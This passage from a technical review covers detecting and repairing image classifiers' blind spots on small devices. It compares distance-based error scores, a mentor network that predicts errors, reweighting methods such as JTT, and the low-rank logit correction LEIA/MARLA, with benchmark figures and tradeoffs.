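| Test images | Damaged or unusual | Ordinary |
| Distance measured to | 100th nearest training image of the predicted class | Average of the predicted class |
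| Reference images | Correctly classified training images | 931 separate, correctly classified images |
| Scale | Percentiles | Standard deviations from the mean |
| Combination | One weight, chosen to rank errors well | Logistic regression, fitted to predict errors |

The scale may explain much of the result. In ShiftGuard's fitting data, confidence averaged 0.981 with a standard deviation of 0.074. Confidences of 0.999 and 0.990 are therefore only 0.12 standard deviations apart, and an ordinary difference in distance can reverse their order. Percentiles spread these values out. Gogulapati suggests a similar explanation but didn't test it.

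ShiftGuard therefore doesn't contradict CANARY, but it shows that a badly combined distance score can hide confident errors. It used one training run, one dataset and a deliberately simple distance. Despite its name, it didn't test distribution shift.

Gogulapati also looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%, with a statistical guarantee. With 250 labelled images, the guarantee requires at least 171 accepted images if none is an error, and 220 if one is. A confidence threshold met this requirement and accepted about 71% of the test images. No threshold on the combined score met it, so a system using that score would have had to reject every image. With 1,000 labelled images, the combined score accepted 80.6%, compared with 84.8% for entropy alone.

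### A second network that predicts errors

Han and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, used a trained network, the "mentor", rather than a hand-designed score to predict when another network, the "mentee", would be wrong. The mentee stays unchanged, and the mentor receives the same image. One of the mentor's outputs approximates the mentee's class probabilities, and the other estimates whether the mentee's answer is right.

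Mentors learned most from images with tiny adversarial changes. The best mentor, SuperMentor, is a vision transformer trained on such images. With a ResNet-50 as the mentee on ImageNet, its average accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 66.7% for the best previous method and 65.1% for a confidence threshold of 0.7. This average gives equal weight to the mentee's right and wrong answers, so guessing scores 50%.

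A mentor with 70.4% accuracy still raises many false alarms. If it is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and a pet camera is wrong on 50 of 1,000 photographs, the mentor flags about 35 of the errors and about 281 correct answers.

Four of the nine kinds of test used adversarial images, which favoured a mentor trained on such images, and only one used unaltered photographs. Han and Zhang think training on adversarial images helps because they lie close to the mentee's decision boundary. If so, it may help less with a blind spot deep inside the wrong class's region.

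Mentors trained on the errors of a ResNet-50 did almost as well at predicting those of a vision transformer, and vice versa. The mentors may have learned which images are difficult in general. This would help an engineer reuse a mentor after compressing a model, but the mentor wouldn't find errors that the compression introduced.

### What detection costs on a small device

Shin and Kim timed CANARY on a desktop graphics card, where it added about 50 microseconds to a single query. Gogulapati used a data-centre card. Except for the figures for ViT-B/16, which Shin and Kim report, the costs below are estimates from the sizes of the networks and vectors:

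| Method | Extra memory | Extra operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| ShiftGuard's distance, 10 classes | 25 KB | About 2,500 |
| CANARY, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Up to 13 MB | About 0.3 million |
| CANARY, ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 0.6 GB | 1.3 million |
| A ResNet-50 mentor at 8 bits | About 26 MB | About 8 billion |

CANARY's main drawback is its memory use. At 8 bits, a ResNet-18 takes up about 11 MB, and the stored vectors would more than double that. Simpler tasks need much less. A pet camera with three classes, 500 reference images per class and 128 one-byte numbers per image would need 192 KB for its vectors, if one byte is precise enough. That might fit in a microcontroller's permanent storage, but it would fill most of a 256 KB working memory.

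A mentor makes more sense on a server that reviews uploaded images than on a small device. Han and Zhang say a mentor needs more parameters than the network it monitors, so a device that could run the mentor could probably run a better classifier.

### More data, or more weight on the same data

Once testers have found a blind spot, the most direct repair is to collect labelled examples from it and retrain. How well this works depends on whether the model can separate those examples from their neighbours.

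Suppose the training set has 1,000 white cats and 50 white dogs, and the network gives them nearly the same feature vectors. A well-calibrated model labels all of them "cat" with confidence 1,000 / 1,050, or 0.95. If engineers add 500 white dogs, the confidence falls to 1,000 / 1,550, or 0.65. The dogs still get the wrong label, but a confidence threshold can now flag them. If engineers add 1,500 instead, the model labels all of them "dog" and gets the white cats wrong.

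Counting each of the original 50 dogs 11 times would also reduce the confidence to 0.65, without new photographs. But a large network may memorise those 50 images, as Sagawa and colleagues found with the blonde men in CelebA. New photographs give the network a better chance of learning a feature that works on other white dogs.

If the engineers don't know which group is failing, they can use a method such as JTT, which trains a model, increases the weight of the training examples it got wrong, and trains again. This can also increase the weight of mislabelled examples, which have high losses however good the model is.

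JTT's performance depends heavily on how engineers choose its settings. *Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.1% when group labels were used to choose the settings, but 48.3% when they weren't, which is below the 57.6% of ordinary training. A repair that doesn't use group labels during training may therefore still need them to choose settings that work well.

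### LEIA: correcting a few directions

Gourabathina and colleagues propose a smaller change, Low-rank Error Informed Adaptation (LEIA), which leaves the feature vectors alone and adjusts only the logits:

1. Train a network normally on 80% of the training data, then freeze it.
2. Run it on the other 20% and give each example a weight proportional to exp(γ × loss). With γ = 1, the weight is 1 divided by the probability of the right label, so a confident error with a probability of 0.1 counts nine times as much as a correct answer with 0.9.
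3. Find the k directions in feature space along which the weighted examples vary most. Let the columns of V be these directions.
4. Learn a small matrix A that adds AᵀVᵀh to the logits, where h is the feature vector. Choose A to minimise the weighted loss.

For a two-class network with 2,048 features and k = 10, A has only 20 adjustable numbers, while retraining the whole last layer would adjust more than 4,000. Having fewer numbers to adjust makes the correction less likely to overfit to individual errors.

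A revised version of the paper calls the method MARLA. On five of its seven datasets, fewer than 0.5% of the available directions held over 95% of the weighted variation. This suggests that a small correction can be enough, but it doesn't prove that errors cluster, because the features of a network with few classes may vary mainly along a few directions whether its answers are right or wrong.

The revised paper gives stronger evidence from artificial data with known failure directions. Corrections along the directions of greatest unweighted variation didn't help, while corrections along the error-weighted directions restored accuracy once enough directions were included. On real data, adjusting the whole last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 82.0%, while the restricted correction raised it to 90.1%.

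The main benchmarks used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, with groups based on the identities they mention. JTT and MARLA had no group labels in these results:

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, JTT | Worst group, MARLA | Change in average accuracy with MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 90.1% | +9.6 points |
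| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 82.8% | +0.2 points |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 71.6% | +6.0 points |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 69.7% | +0.2 points |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 60.4% | 75.3% | −9.0 points |

These are large improvements for such a small correction, although other methods did slightly better on Waterbirds and CheXpert. The gain in average accuracy on CivilComments is doubtful, because another table in the paper lists the average for ordinary training as 92.3%, not 85.4%. Compared with the higher figure, MARLA lowered the average by about a point.

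### Sending the repair to a device

LEIA's correction need not make the deployed model any larger or slower. If the original last layer computes Wh + b, the corrected logits are

Wh + b + AᵀVᵀh = (W + AᵀVᵀ)h + b

Engineers can add AᵀVᵀ to the old weights and send the device a replacement last layer. For a network with 1,280 features and three classes, this layer has about 3,800 weights, which take up 8 KB at 16 bits. Rounding the weights to 8 bits could erase small corrections, so keeping this layer at 16 bits would be safer.

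In principle, the device itself could also learn the correction. The earlier layers stay fixed, so it would need to store only feature vectors and their correct labels. Getting representative labels is harder. If one owner keeps correcting the label on the same white dog, the device could learn to call every white animal a dog.

Such a repair leaves the feature vectors unchanged, so engineers could keep CANARY's stored distances, but they would need to recalculate the confidence percentiles and the weight. Retraining the whole network changes the feature space, so they would have to rebuild everything.

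### When a repair moves the problem

The main objection to all these methods is that fixing one weakness can make another worse. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) reports that on UrbanCars, a dataset with two misleading cues, methods that reduced reliance on one cue could increase reliance on the other.

Repairing one region can also cause errors in a neighbouring one. Suppose white dogs make up 0.2% of a pet camera's photographs and white cats 3%. A repair that corrects 70% of the white dogs adds 0.14 points to overall accuracy. If it also introduces errors on 5% of the white cats, it subtracts 0.15 points. Overall accuracy then falls slightly, though a test on white dogs alone would show a large improvement.

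Gourabathina and colleagues prove that naming only some of the groups carries this risk. Ordinary training minimises average loss, while a method called Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst named group. The argument has three steps:

1. If Group DRO, with every group named, gives a different model from ordinary training, that model has a higher loss on at least one group. Otherwise it would have matched or beaten the lowest possible average.
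2. Remove that group from the list and run Group DRO again. The previous model may still be a solution, in which case the omitted group is worse off than under ordinary training.
3. If it isn't, the new solution does better on the groups still listed. It can't also do better on the omitted group, because then it would have beaten the previous model when every group was named.

The proof shows that there is always some group whose omission could be harmful, unless ordinary training is already a solution. It doesn't show that the harm is large or that every omitted group suffers.

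Their experiments give mixed evidence. On CivilComments, they let methods use labels for one identity, such as "Muslim", and measured the worst accuracy across all identities. Ordinary training scored 48.0%, while Group DRO scored 62.9% to 66.7%, depending on the labeled identity, so protecting one group helped the worst-served group overall. But a method that retrained the last layer with extra weight on poorly classified examples scored about 38%, although its results varied widely between runs.

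On the clinical dataset GRACE, eight methods had worst-group accuracies below 60% when researchers chose their settings using only age groups, compared with 91.1% for ordinary training. Several of the same methods scored between 86% and 89% when the researchers used every relevant group. This result is hard to explain, although it appears to strongly support Li and colleagues. Average accuracy also fell, in one case to 69%, so accuracy must have been low for at least one age group too. Choosing settings by the worst age group's accuracy should have ruled out such a model if better settings were available.

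MARLA had the best worst-group accuracy in six of the nine tests with partial group labels, so repairing one blind spot doesn't always create a worse one. But on CheXpert, with no group labels, it raised worst-group accuracy by 33.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 9.0 points, so many patients outside the worst group must have received worse predictions. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on which errors cause the most harm.

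### Does a small model have room for the repair?

If a blind spot forms its own group in feature space, a new last layer may be enough to fix it, but one layer can label only a limited number of groups independently. With d features, a linear boundary between two classes can give any pattern of labels to up to d + 1 points, unless the points line up in special ways. If each point is the centre of a region, a network with 64 features can label 65 centres freely, and one with 768 features can label 769. Whole regions are harder to fit than their centres, so the practical limits are lower.

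If white dogs and white cats have the same feature vectors, no last layer can label both correctly. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover information the features lack. Retraining the whole network might add the missing feature, but a small network may have to lose another to fit it. In the earlier example with eight groups of inputs, the small model learned the five most common groups and had an error rate of 7%. If it learned the 4% group instead of the 5% group, its error rate would rise to 8%.

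Real networks don't always face such a strict trade-off, because one feature can help several groups. Sagawa and colleagues got their best worst-group result on Waterbirds from a small classifier, after weighting the groups. When Tran and colleagues applied their remedy to a small, heavily pruned network, the gap between groups narrowed, but much of that change may have come from lower accuracy in the best group. The outcome probably depends on whether the network has unused capacity.

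A small model that can't learn to tell white dogs from white cats can still learn to assign lower confidence to its labels for them. In the example with 500 extra white dogs, its confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.65 without any new feature. The camera could then ask its owner or pass the photograph to a larger model. The repair would require extra queries, including for many white cats that the model had labelled correctly, but the model would no longer mislabel those dogs with high confidence.
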